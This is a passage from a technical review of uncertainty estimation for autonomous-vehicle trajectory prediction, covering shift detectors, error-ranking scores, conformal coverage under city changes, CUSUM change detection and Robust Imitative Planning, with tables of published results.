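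The Shifts data would support better controls. Scoring the unused wet Moscow scenes separately from dry scenes in the new cities would show how strongly the detector responds to the change in weather and to the change in city. Comparing only vehicles with similar speeds and manoeuvres would remove differences in traffic mix. Researchers could also retrain the predictor and detector on data that includes Ann Arbor. If the detector still gave high scores to Ann Arbor scenes held out of training, it would be responding to something other than unfamiliarity.

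Another option is to run the detectors on the Waymo splits that Navarro and colleagues made and have so far used only to measure accuracy. Their random split would serve as a check, since a shift detector should score about 50% on it. Besides unusual road layouts, they withheld critical traffic situations, which raised brier-minFDE by an average of 9%. In another test, they withheld scenes with many road users irrelevant to the self-driving car and deleted those road users before testing, which raised brier-minFDE by 20%. The splits can't replace Shifts for studying weather, since Navarro and colleagues note that driving datasets made up of tracks generally don't record weather or time of day.

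### Other recent detectors

Other work from 2025 and 2026 offers little evidence about real changes of city or sensors, even where the reported scores are much higher. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, report AUROCs of 93% and 95% for two predictors, using data from nuScenes, American motorways and Chinese city streets. However, they created the shift by altering the recorded tracks to make the forecasts worse, and their detector monitors forecast errors, so the shift was designed to affect what the detector measures. In the main test, the detector was also given the distribution of errors after the shift. Without this information, the AUROC was 89.5%.

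*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes a later detector that needs no such knowledge. It reached 84% to 93% on the same three sources. The alterations moved each position by at most 1 m, and about 0.5 m on average, but raised the average forecast error by 148%. By comparison, HiVT's minADE on Shifts rose by 20% in the new cities, so a detector that reliably catches the larger increase may miss the smaller one.

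In the 2026 comparison, a latent Gaussian mixture reached AUROCs of 62% to 74%. However, Guo and Su applied it to forecast errors instead of encoder features, so these figures don't show whether the original method would do better outside Shifts. Both of their detectors also work only once the true path is known. *Forecasting the Past* avoids this delay by using motion that the car has already observed.

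In *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025) added evidential uncertainty to HiVT and tested it on Argoverse data similar to its training data. The model's uncertainty was higher where the encoder's features were sparse, as a shift detector's should be, but they didn't test it on a new city. Their examples of high uncertainty were mostly complicated interactions, such as a pedestrian close to a vehicle, while the largest errors mostly involved fast cars driving straight ahead.

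## Whether failure detection still works after a larger shift

A company could tolerate poor shift detection if its uncertainty score still identified the worst forecasts in a new city. On the Shifts data, the best scores do this almost as well in the new cities as in Moscow. Results for larger shifts are fewer and more mixed.

### Predicting the forecast's own error

Wiederer and colleagues gave HiVT a second module, alongside their latent Gaussian mixture, that estimates the error of each forecast. They measured the frozen predictor's errors on the Moscow scenes and trained a small network to estimate them from the encoder's 128 features. The network has 5,712 parameters and takes 0.09 milliseconds per forecast.

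The network learns the logarithm of the weighted ADE, which keeps a few huge errors from dominating its training but makes it underestimate the average error in scenes where the error varies widely. If forecasts at one junction are off by 0.5 m half the time and by 8 m the other half, the average error is 4.25 m, but the average logarithm corresponds to √(0.5 × 8) = 2 m. A scene with a steady error of 3 m would therefore rank as more worrying, even though its average error is lower.

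R-AUC depends on the size of the errors, so comparing it between cities requires a correction. Setting forecasts aside in random order gives an R-AUC of half the average error, which is 0.516 for Moscow (average error 1.031 m) and 0.617 for the shifted data (1.234 m). Dividing each R-AUC by its random-order value gives a percentage, where 100% is no better than random and lower is better.

| Score from HiVT | R-AUC, Moscow | R-AUC, shifted | Share of random, Moscow | Share of random, shifted |
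|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error network | 0.222 | 0.272 | 43% | 44% |
| Negative log-likelihood under the predicted paths | 0.232 | 0.293 | 45% | 47% |
| Gaussian process on the features | 0.253 | 0.316 | 49% | 51% |
| Average confidence in the paths | 0.421 | 0.525 | 82% | 85% |
| Latent Gaussian mixture | 0.436 | 0.462 | 85% | 75% |

Errors were 20% larger in the new cities, but the error network ranked them almost as well as in Moscow. For the two sets together, a perfect ranking would score 0.190, which is 35% of the value for a random ranking, so the network's 43% is close to the limit. Wiederer and colleagues don't give the limit for each set. If a few forecasts accounted for more of the total error in the new cities than in Moscow, the limit there would be lower, and the network's 44% would be somewhat worse than it looks.

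The latent mixture was the best of these scores at detecting shift but ranked errors poorly. It was the only one whose error ranking improved in the new cities, perhaps because more of the errors there came from unfamiliar scenes.

Parked vehicles make the good results look better than they are. Suppose half the vehicles are parked and have no forecast error, and the rest have an average error of 2 m. A score based only on whether a vehicle is parked would set aside the moving ones first, in random order. The curve would fall from 1 m to zero by the halfway point, giving an R-AUC of 0.25, or 50% of the random value. Parked vehicles are common in Shifts, so the error network's ranking may partly reflect this simple distinction, which would hold in any city. Calculating R-AUC for moving vehicles alone would show how well the harder task of ranking them carries over.

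### Why a good error estimate can miss the shift

The error network's AUROC for detecting shift was 52.3%, but a perfect estimate of the error would have done little better. If the errors are log-normal, their logarithms follow a bell curve, which needs a standard deviation of about 1.3 for a perfect ranking to reach 35% of the random value. A 20% increase in every error raises each logarithm by 0.18, or 0.14 standard deviations. The AUROC is then Φ(0.14/√2), or 54%.

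Even a score that tracked prediction errors perfectly would not show which cities were new. This supports the decision by Wiederer and colleagues to use separate modules.

### The Shifts baselines and challenge entries

Entrants to the public competition on the Shifts data had to submit an uncertainty score with every prediction, according to *Introducing the Shifts Challenge* (2021), a post by OATML, the Oxford research group that helped run the competition. Two entries, VNT and ViT, can be compared with the baselines and HiVT using figures for the familiar and shifted test data combined.

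| Predictor | Uncertainty score | Weighted ADE | R-AUC | Share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, one model | Average path confidence | 1.164 m | 0.293 | 50% |
| Behavioural cloning, five models | Average path confidence | 1.082 m | 0.258 | 48% |
| Deep imitative model, one model | Average path confidence | 1.618 m | 0.458 | 57% |
| Deep imitative model, five models | Average path confidence | 1.490 m | 0.411 | 55% |
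| VNT | Gaussian process | 1.326 m | 0.327 | 49% |
| ViT | Error network | 1.850 m | 0.455 | 49% |
| HiVT | Error network | 1.072 m | 0.232 | 43% |

ViT's R-AUC is 39% higher than VNT's because its weighted ADE is larger. The two models ranked their own errors equally well relative to random order. HiVT still leads on this relative measure, so its low R-AUC is due to better ranking as well as more accurate forecasts.

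Using five models instead of one improved the baselines' ranking by one or two points but didn't help them detect the shift. Average path confidence is a useful score for behavioural cloning but a poor one for HiVT, where its share was 82% or more. A company that switches predictors may therefore need to retest its score, even in the same city.

The competition measured errors by negative log-likelihood with every spread fixed at 1 m. By that measure, an HiVT trained with fixed spreads had an R-AUC of 2.207, against 2.571 for ViT and 2.619 for VNT. But HiVT's R-AUC was 37% of the value for random ranking, compared with 34% for VNT, so its lead came from better forecasts. VNT may not have ranked errors better despite its lower percentage, because a few large misses can dominate this measure, and large misses are easier to rank first.

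### Training uncertainty to match the error

Another option is to change the predictor's own training so that its confidence follows its accuracy. Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, sort forecasts into four groups according to whether the error is low (L) or high (H) and whether the model is certain (C) or uncertain (U). Low errors should go with certainty and high errors with uncertainty, so they add the following term to the usual loss:

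L_align = −ln[(n_LC + n_HU) / (n_LC + n_LU + n_HC + n_HU)]

where each n is the size of a group. If 70 of 100 forecasts are in the right groups, the term is −ln 0.70 = 0.36. Raising that to 75 lowers it to 0.29.

Whole-number counts don't change smoothly as the network changes, so training uses fractions instead. Kose and colleagues halve each error in metres and apply the tanh function to get a number between 0 and 1, and they rescale the certainty to the same range. Errors below 1.6 m count as low. A forecast with an error of 1 m and a certainty of 0.9 adds (1 − tanh 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.48 to the count of accurate, certain forecasts.

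The first version made the forecasts worse. For behavioural cloning, weighted ADE rose from 1.481 to 1.880 m, a 27% increase that Kose and colleagues describe as slight. Counting the accurate, certain group three times brought the error down to 1.456 m, below its original level.

The table shows how well behavioural cloning's uncertainty follows its errors with and without the extra term. The correlation is Pearson's, which is 1 when uncertainty and error lie exactly on a rising straight line. The AUROC measures how well the uncertainty detects errors above 1.6 m.

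| Training | Correlation, familiar | Correlation, shifted | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.476 | 0.529 | 75.6% | 81.7% |
| With the added term | 0.557 | 0.624 | 81.1% | 83.3% |

Both models detected their own large errors better on the shifted data than on the familiar data. The added term raised the correlation by a similar amount on both datasets, but its effect on AUROC was 5.5 points on the familiar data and only 1.6 on the shifted data.

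The deep imitative model shows the same pattern at 95% retention, the level that matters most in practice. Kose and colleagues measure F1, which combines the share of kept forecasts that are acceptable with the share of acceptable forecasts that are kept. The added term raised F1 from 0.851 to 0.881 on familiar data but only from 0.884 to 0.888 on shifted data.

The shift in this experiment seems to have been very mild. Behavioural cloning's weighted ADE was only 3% higher on the shifted data, against 27% higher in the original benchmark results that Wiederer and colleagues quote. The baseline's error on familiar data also differs (1.475 m and 1.104 m), so the two sets of figures shouldn't be combined.

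### From a Chinese junction to Bulgaria and the United States

Shao, Xu and colleagues, who also ran the six-intersection study, tested failure detection directly in *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving* (2023). They trained an ensemble of five predictors on a signalised junction in China and tested it on one in Bulgaria and one in the United States. Their predictor, an extension of GRIP++, first classifies the manoeuvre as going straight, turning left, turning right or stopping, then forecasts a path for that manoeuvre over the next three seconds.

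For the first step, a failure is a wrong manoeuvre. The table gives the AUROC for detecting these failures, followed by the average value of two of the scores.

| | China | Bulgaria | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, total entropy | 91.1% | 91.4% | 79.2% |
| AUROC, highest probability | 91.8% | 91.2% | 79.3% |
| AUROC, mutual information | 86.4% | 86.3% | 75.2% |
| Average total entropy | 0.318 | 0.299 | 0.429 |
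| Average mutual information | 0.068 | 0.100 | 0.148 |

The ranking was as good in Bulgaria as before the move. It was clearly worse in the United States, though still far better than chance. Mutual information, the part of the entropy that measures disagreement between models, rose by 47% in Bulgaria and more than doubled in the United States, but it was the worst of these scores at finding wrong manoeuvres in all three places. A car using this ensemble would therefore do best with two different scores, one to detect the shift and one to detect wrong manoeuvres.

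For the second step, Shao and colleagues ranked forecasts by how far apart the five predicted paths were. Their improvement score is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect ranking. With error measured by minADE, the score fell from 0.725 in China to 0.656 in Bulgaria and 0.617 in the United States, so the spread of the paths kept most of its value for predicting error.

However, a car wouldn't have the information needed for these path results, because they use the five paths predicted for the manoeuvre that the vehicle later made. Shao and colleagues also tried a score that doesn't require knowing the manoeuvre. It averages the five models' paths for each possible manoeuvre and measures how far apart those averages are, so it reflects doubt about the manoeuvre rather than disagreement between models. It reached only 0.636 in China, and they don't report it for the other two countries.

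Even with that advantage, ranking the forecasts well did not ensure that the remaining ones were accurate. Averaged over the whole retention curve, the error of the forecasts still in use was 0.119 m in China, 0.210 m in Bulgaria and 0.413 m in the United States. Setting forecasts aside at random in China gave an error of 0.259 m, which is still lower than the American error with ranking.

Even without a shift, failure detection also depended heavily on the predictor. On ordinary nuScenes data, the spread of the output paths gave an improvement score of 0.730 for a single Trajectron++ and 0.242 for a single PGP. Ensembles raised these to 0.778 and 0.271. PGP draws some of its internal values at random and then groups the resulting paths into clusters, so the spread of its final paths partly reflects those steps. If failure detection worked poorly for such a predictor in a new city, it would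 be hard to tell whether the shift was the cause without also testing it on ordinary data.

### Correlations on nuScenes before and after corruption

For the ensemble of three different networks, Distelzweig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between total uncertainty and minADE on ordinary nuScenes data, so a linear relation with uncertainty explains about 14% of the variance in error. The correlation was 0.28 for epistemic uncertainty alone and 0.36 for aleatoric uncertainty alone, although epistemic uncertainty was better at identifying corrupted scenes.

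For single networks, the correlation with error was only 0.15 to 0.27. Distelzweig and colleagues also tried a measure from Robust Imitative Planning, the variance between models in the log-likelihood of a path. Its correlation with error was 0.06 for the mixed ensemble and at most 0.17 for the other ensembles. This may help explain why penalizing disagreement did so little for the Shifts baselines, which used a related measure.

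Corrupting the data lowered the correlation between total uncertainty and error in most cases and raised it in some. The mixed ensemble still had a higher correlation than each single network under every corruption, so combining different designs seems to help.

Pearson's correlation between uncertainty and error can fall without uncertainty becoming worse at ranking the errors. If four forecasts have uncertainties of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4 m, the correlation is 1. Raising the last error to 40 m lowers it to 0.80, although the ranking is still perfect. Corruptions that produce a few enormous errors could have the same effect, so retention curves for the corrupted data would be more informative.

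Gilles studied uncertainty across Argoverse, nuScenes, Interaction and Shifts, a wider range of real changes than any of the tests above. The method computes an uncertainty score from a heatmap of where the vehicle might end up. Gilles reports that the method can improve forecasts across datasets, but better average accuracy doesn't establish that the score identifies the bad forecasts. Distelzweig and colleagues describe the score as the heatmap's variance, while Wiederer and colleagues describe it as an integral over the heatmap. If it is the variance, it will also be high at an ordinary junction where the vehicle could go in more than one direction.

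### Switching to a simpler predictor

A system can use failure detection to replace a doubtful forecast with one from a simpler method. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) pairs MTR with a constant-velocity formula and trains a selector to choose between the two for each vehicle.

The selector scores a candidate forecast for a given scene. During training, it receives a forecast from each method and learns to score the more accurate one higher. Li and colleagues train it at the same time as MTR, so its training data also include the poor forecasts that MTR makes early on. These are meant to help it recognize bad forecasts without any data from the new setting.

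They trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse, then did the reverse. The alternative selector in the table switches to constant velocity when the variance between three copies of MTR exceeds a threshold.

| Method | minADE, Waymo to Argoverse | minFDE, Waymo to Argoverse | minADE, Argoverse to Waymo | minFDE, Argoverse to Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR alone | 6.85 m | 12.88 m | 5.03 m | 9.79 m |
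| Constant velocity alone | 3.27 m | 8.04 m | 6.57 m | 16.64 m |
| Choice by ensemble variance | 4.19 m | 9.98 m | 6.15 m | 14.97 m |
| Choice by trained selector | 3.05 m | 7.14 m | 4.41 m | 8.38 m |
| MTR trained on the test dataset | 0.41 m | 0.84 m | 0.75 m | 1.53 m |

The trained selector beat both of its components in both directions, and did so again when Wayformer replaced MTR. Always choosing the same method can't achieve that, so the selector must have recognised some of the cases in which MTR was worse. On Argoverse, though, using constant velocity for every vehicle would have given 94% of the selector's improvement in minADE over MTR. The selector's contribution is clearer on Waymo, where constant velocity was worse overall.

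Using ensemble variance to decide which vehicles get a constant-velocity prediction gave the same minADE as would have come from choosing a random 74% of vehicles on Argoverse, or a random 72% on Waymo. Li and colleagues conclude that the variance is a noisy measure.

Another reason may be that choosing a fallback is a different task from detecting a failure. If a car is about to turn at an unfamiliar junction, MTR's forecast might be 3 m off and the ensemble's forecasts might differ widely, so the high variance correctly indicates a poor forecast. But the constant-velocity forecast, which goes straight on, might be 9 m off. The selector is trained on comparisons between the two methods, while the variance does not measure how good the alternative is.

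The size of MTR's errors also limits how far the experiment's results apply to ordinary moves between cities. On Argoverse, MTR's minADE was 17 times that of the locally trained version. In tests by Feng and colleagues, a Waymo-trained MTR had a brier-minFDE of 3.63 on Argoverse 2, so its average endpoint error must have been below 3.63 m. The endpoint error of 12.88 m here suggests a more basic problem than unfamiliar traffic, such as a difference in how the two datasets represent tracks. Failures that large may be easier to detect than those a company would meet in a new city.

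The selector made forecasts slightly worse on data that matched MTR's training. Because it can only choose from the forecasts it is given, its error on Argoverse was still more than seven times that of the local MTR.

### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

Even with a perfect ranking, the threshold at which a car slows down or ignores a forecast can be wrong in a new city. In an invented example, a company sets the threshold at 3.5 in its home city.

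| Place | Uncertainty scores | Errors | Forecasts set aside | Largest error still in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home city | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 m | 1 of 4 | 3 m |
| New city A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 6, 8 m | 1 of 4 | 6 m |
| New city B | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 m | 3 of 4 | 1 m |

The ranking and the R-AUC as a share of random are both perfect in all three places. But in city A the car relies on a forecast that is 6 m off, and in city B it discards forecasts that were acceptable at home.

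Bulgaria resembles city A. The ensemble trained in China ranked its wrong manoeuvres as well in Bulgaria as in China, but its average total entropy was 6% lower in Bulgaria. The share of wrong manoeuvres among retained forecasts, averaged over all retention levels, rose from 1.2% to 2.2%. Unless the distribution of scores changed shape, a threshold set in China would not have produced more alarms in Bulgaria, although mistakes were more common there. In the United States, average entropy rose by 35%, and the same share of wrong manoeuvres rose to 9.1%, more than seven times its value in China.

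The preserved ranking on Shifts does not show whether thresholds would still work in new cities. A simple check would be to convert the error network's output from log error to metres and compare its average estimate with the average error in each city. If its average estimate in Tel Aviv matched the average error in Moscow, it would be about a sixth too low. There is some reason to expect this, since the network was trained only on Moscow scenes.

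A company can partly correct its thresholds without knowing any true outcomes. It could record uncertainty scores in the new city for a few days, then choose the threshold that flags the most uncertain 5% of forecasts. This controls how many forecasts it flags but not how large the errors are in the rest. To control those errors, it has to compare forecasts with what the vehicles did next.

### Results by size of shift

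The table lists these tests alongside the shifts for which researchers have measured the loss of accuracy. The studies measure error growth with different metrics and baselines, so the ordering by error growth is only approximate. A dash means that none of the studies discussed here reports a result.

| Change | Error growth | Ranking of errors at home | Ranking after the change | Fixed threshold after the change |
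|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar road layouts within Waymo | 11% | – | – | – |
| Between Boston and Singapore, nuScenes | 12% to 17% | – | – | – |
| Moscow to other cities and weather, error network | 20% | 43% of random | 44% of random | – |
| Between nuPlan cities | 23% to 104% | – | – | – |
| Labelled tracks replaced by a real tracker | 56% | – | – | – |
| Chinese junction to Bulgaria, total entropy | – | AUROC 91.1% | AUROC 91.4% | – |
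| Chinese junction to the United States, total entropy | – | AUROC 91.1% | AUROC 79.2% | – |
| Corrupted nuScenes, mixed ensemble | Higher | Correlation 0.38 | Mostly lower | – |
| Between Argoverse and Waymo, ensemble variance | About 570% to 1,570% | – | – | No better than random choice of fallback |

Ranking held up in the two mildest tests and weakened in the American one, which is consistent with a gradual decline in failure detection as the shift grows. But the tests used different predictors and scores, so they don't establish a trend. Nobody has yet tested one predictor with one score on increasingly large shifts. The most useful test to add may be on the nuPlan cities, where the recording method stays the same and accuracy often drops much more than in Shifts.

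Some of the dashes could be filled with little work. Navarro and colleagues give each predictor a stability score for displacement errors, misses and collisions, dividing the errors of a copy trained on a random split by those of the copy facing the shift. Adding R-AUC as a share of the random baseline would show whether the predictor's uncertainty is as stable as its accuracy. The gradient score from *Forecasting the Past* also needs to be tested on detecting errors, since De Vita and colleagues evaluated it on detecting shift, and the results from Moscow show that success at one is a poor guide to success at the other.

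## Coverage guarantees and alarms over many scenes

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold to match a stated error rate. It draws a region around each forecast that should contain the road user's true position in, for example, 90% of cases.

### From past errors to a radius

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained predictor and some recordings that played no part in its training, called calibration data.

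1. Run the predictor on n calibration scenes and record the endpoint error in each.
2. Sort the errors and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of misses.
3. Draw a circle with that radius around every new predicted endpoint.

With 19 errors and α = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 2.4 m, every circle gets a radius of 2.4 m. A new error from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within that radius with probability 18/20, or 90%. A bad predictor gets large circles with the same coverage. For a predictor with several modes, an engineer can use minFDE as the error and draw a circle around each predicted endpoint.

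The argument requires exchangeability, which means shuffling the calibration and new scenes together would not change their statistics. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), the new case has to follow the same distribution as the calibration set.

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this on 49,787 nuScenes tracks in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Their predictor was a formula that assumes constant speed and heading for six seconds. With 1,000 calibration tracks, the average radius was 24.0 m and the average coverage was 90.1%. The radius is large because the formula misses every turn and change of speed over those six seconds.

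That 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. When Long and colleagues drew 1,000 different sets, only 55% of them gave a radius that covered at least 90% of the remaining tracks. A slightly higher quantile, with an average radius of 24.8 m, raised that share of sets to 89%, and a radius of 26.8 m was enough for practically every set.

### Coverage in another city

If errors grow in a new city, the old radius covers less than promised, by an amount that depends on how the errors are distributed. The table illustrates this with calculated, not measured, values, assuming that every error grows by the same factor and that the radius covered exactly 90% at home. In the narrow distribution, errors along and across the road follow independent bell curves of equal width. The wide distribution is log-normal, with the spread of 1.3 estimated earlier for HiVT's errors on Shifts.

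| Errors in the new city | Coverage, narrow distribution | Coverage, wide distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Same as at home | 90% | 90% |
| 20% larger | 80% | 87% |
| 50% larger | 64% | 83% |
| Twice as large | 44% | 77% |

The wide distribution loses less because its radius was generous to begin with, at 5.3 times the median error compared with 1.8 times.

Long and colleagues measured a similar drop in coverage when they calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on turning ones. The 90th-percentile error rose from 20.2 to 29.7 m, and coverage fell to 66.9%. The narrow distribution would give 66% coverage for that increase in error.

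They also calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, where almost nothing changed (23.9 m against 23.7 m). But their predictions came from a constant-velocity formula, which has no parameters trained on Boston data. When Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot in Boston and tested it in Singapore, it scored more than 60% worse than a model trained in Singapore. The nuScenes result is therefore no reason to expect a neural network's circles to remain valid in a new city.

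One remedy is to make the circles larger in advance. Long and colleagues added 5 m to the radius and 5 percentage points to the quantile, which brought coverage of turning vehicles back to 90.5% with a radius of 30.2 m. A version meant to hold for nearly every calibration set needed a radius of 36.7 m. Someone has to choose these allowances before seeing any errors from the new setting, and a 30 m circle can fill a whole junction. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies a similar idea to planning, and notes that earlier methods for covering all the time steps of a path at once don't keep their coverage under shift.

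Recalibrating on local recordings is more promising. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) trained pedestrian predictors on data from four places, calibrated them on half the recordings from a fifth and tested them on the other half. Coverage averaged 90.9% against a target of 90%. The calibration and test data came from the same place, so exchangeability roughly held, although the paper presents the result as robustness to a new distribution. The test does show that only the calibration data have to be local, not the data used to train the predictor.

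In the same paper, circles calibrated on slow nuScenes traffic had 99.8% coverage on fast traffic. The paper's conclusion that coverage never falls short under a change of speed is too strong, because circles calibrated on fast traffic, which is easier, would probably be too small for slow traffic.

Local calibration needs little data. For 90% coverage, nine errors are enough to get a finite radius, and 135 are enough for two of the stricter corrections that Long and colleagues tested. But the errors have to be independent, and errors from 135 forecasts of one queue at a traffic light are not.

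The car's own behaviour can also spoil the calibration. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that a planner using these regions drives differently, and other road users react to the change. For example, if larger circles make the car hang back, other drivers may start to cut in, a behaviour missing from the calibration recordings. The paper proposes alternating between driving and recalibrating until the regions stop changing.

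### Correcting the radius during the drive

Online correction drops the assumption of exchangeability and adjusts the radius after every result:

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + γ(mₜ − α)

where r is the radius, γ the step size, and m is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 m, a miss adds 0.45 m and a hit removes 0.05 m. These balance when one forecast in ten misses.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After T forecasts,

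(share of misses) − α = (r_T+1 − r₁)/(γT)

The radius can't grow without limit, because once it exceeds the largest possible error, every forecast is a hit and the radius shrinks. If it stays between 0 and 10 m, the share of misses after 1,000 forecasts is within 10/(0.5 × 1,000) = 2 percentage points of the target, whatever city the car is in. After 100 forecasts the bound is 20 points, which is too loose to be much use. *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2023) attributes the steadier coverage it found on Waymo data to a guarantee of this kind. Calibrated regions there stayed above their 95% target but were larger than uncalibrated ones.

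The guarantee applies to average coverage over many scenes, not to each scene. If junctions make up 10% of the scenes on a route, a car whose predictions miss at every junction and nowhere else still meets a 90% coverage target exactly.

It also allows poor coverage at the start. Suppose a new city needs a radius of 4 m and the car arrives with 2 m. If each miss adds 0.45 m, the radius takes at least five misses to reach 4 m. The car also has to wait five seconds to check a five-second forecast, so it makes several forecasts with the old radius before it gets any feedback from the new city.

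### CUQDS on Argoverse

*CUQDS* (Huang, He and Miao, 2025) uses a Gaussian process to estimate a spread σ for each forecast. The region is the forecast plus or minus q·σ, so it is wider where the estimated uncertainty is higher. An online correction step adjusts the multiplier q.

Their rule compares the target with the average miss rate so far, including the validation data, whereas the rule above compares it with the latest result. Their rule therefore adjusts slowly in a new city. If 10% of the 39,472 validation forecasts missed and the car then misses 30% of its first 1,000 forecasts somewhere new, the running average is still only 10.5%, so q barely moves. The simple sum behind the long-run guarantee also doesn't apply to this rule.

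The target was 90% coverage.

| Predictor | No calibration | With online correction |
|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 60.3% | 83.2% |
| LaneGCN | 49.7% | 74.6% |
| LBA | 57.0% | 72.1% |
| LBF | 56.9% | 71.6% |

Online correction helped every predictor, but none reached the target. Huang and colleagues also tried ordinary split conformal prediction with LaneGCN, and coverage was only 40.2%.

Huang and colleagues did not test coverage in an unseen city. They used the first Argoverse dataset, recorded in Miami and Pittsburgh, and held out neither city. They trained and calibrated on parts of its official training set and tested on its official validation set. With so much calibration data and no deliberate shift, a fixed multiplier should have covered close to 90%. Either the two official sets differ more than one would expect or something went wrong in the calibration, and it is unclear from the paper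 which happened. The result supports updating the multiplier when a fixed one is badly off.

### Averaging weak scores

A conformal region deals with the size of errors. Detecting a shift in the surroundings is a separate problem, and the scores for single scenes were weak at it. But a car encounters thousands of scenes in a day, and averaging their scores makes a small difference easier to detect.

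Suppose again that familiar and shifted scores follow bell curves of equal width whose means are d standard deviations apart. Averaging n independent scores narrows both curves by a factor of √n and leaves the means where they were, so

AUROC = Φ(d√n/√2)

The latent Gaussian mixture's 56.8% on Shifts corresponds to d = 0.24 and would rise to 95% with averaging over about 90 scenes. The gradient score's 71% corresponds to d = 0.78 and would reach 95% with about 9 scenes. Even the 52.8% of a single behavioural-cloning model would reach 95% with about 550 scenes.

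Successive scenes are not independent. A car waiting at a red light scores the same parked vehicles repeatedly, and all scenes from one drive share a time of day and a part of town. The table shows how many scenes it would take to reach 95% under two simple kinds of correlation. In the first, neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9, which fades as scores get further apart in time. In the second, any two scores from the same drive have a correlation of 0.1, however far apart they are.

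| Score | Independent | Fading correlation | Constant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Gaussian mixture | 92 | about 1,740 | Never (limit of 71%) |
| Gradient score | 9 | about 160 | about 70 |

If the correlation between scenes fades as they get further apart, a longer drive can make up for it. Correlation that stays constant limits how much a company can learn from one drive, however long, because averaging can't remove what all the scenes have in common. To get past that limit, the company would have to pool separate drives, ideally by different cars on different days.

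A batch AUROC of 95% is still modest, because a threshold that gives false alarms on 5% of home batches would detect 75% of batches from the new city. Detecting 95% of them with 1% false alarms would require batches of about 26 independent scenes with the gradient score and about 270 with the mixture.

Averaging also makes every other steady difference easier to detect, such as more parked cars or slightly rougher tracks. A Sunday in the home city could set off the alarm, so the threshold should be based on whole drives there on many kinds of day. A car hardly needs a detector to identify the city, since it already has its location. Pooled scores would be more useful for detecting changes that nobody has recorded, such as a sensor slipping out of calibration, though they wouldn't show which forecasts to distrust.

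### Detecting when a change begins

An average over a fixed batch reacts slowly if the change comes halfway through. Sequential change detection updates a running total after every score. The best-known method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), uses

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ln[g(eₜ)/f(eₜ)])

where f is the density of the monitored value e before the change and g its density afterwards. It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. If errors average 1 m at home and 2 m after the change, both with a standard deviation of 1 m, each step adds e − 1.5. Errors of 1.0, 0.6, 2.4, 1.9 and 2.6 m then give totals of 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.4. Ordinary errors keep pulling the total back to zero, while a lasting increase makes it climb.

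For independent values, the detection delay is roughly b divided by the KL divergence of f from g, which is d²/2 for the bell curves above. If a company accepts one false alarm every ten hours at one score per second, or one per 36,000 scores, then b is ln 36,000 = 10.5. The gradient score would then take about 34 seconds to detect the Shifts cities, and the latent mixture would take about six minutes. Correlation between successive scores would lengthen both delays.

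*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) applied CUSUM to the forecast errors of GRIP++ and a second network. On ApolloScape, a set of Chinese city recordings, CUSUM detected the change after 3 samples, compared with 15 and 50 for two simpler tests at the same false-alarm rate. The delay rose to 5 samples when only the mean and variance of the errors after the change were available, and to 8 when this was also true of the errors before it.

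These delays are for a severe, artificial change. Guo and colleagues altered one position in each vehicle's history, which raised GRIP++'s average error from 1.68 to 4.15 m, far more than the 20% rise in HiVT's errors on Shifts. Their detector can work without g if an engineer supplies the smallest increase worth detecting, but it can miss an increase if that value is too high. It detected a true increase of 2.5 with a setting of 1 but not with a setting of 5.

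The later detector by Guo and Su accounts for prediction errors that alternate between low and high even in familiar conditions, for example as the car moves from a motorway to a busy junction. It estimates which of the two modes the car is in and compares each error with those typical of that mode. In simulations where modes persisted for a while, this cut the detection delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps. False alarms still came about every 2,200 steps, or about every 19 minutes at two steps a second.

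Guo and Su infer the mode from the error itself, so if a new city has more difficult scenes, their method may mistake the large errors for ordinary time in the high-error mode and miss the shift. Running CUSUM on the gradient score would avoid waiting for the true path. The Shifts data would allow a first test, though its ten-second scenes would have to be joined to imitate a drive.

### Robust Imitative Planning

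An uncertainty signal can also change how the car drives. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) does this with Robust Imitative Planning, which the Shifts baselines later adapted. Several models, each trained to imitate an expert driver, score every candidate path by its log-probability. The planner then picks the path with the highest average score or the highest minimum score.

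For example, two models might score one path −2 and −20 and another −6 and −7. The worst-case rule chooses the second path because neither model assigns it a very low likelihood.

The tests used CARNOVEL, a set of tasks in the driving simulator CARLA. The models were trained in one simulated town and then tested on road types that the town lacked. The table gives the share of runs that reached the destination without an infraction.

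| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best rating | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average rating | 84% | 98% | 38% |
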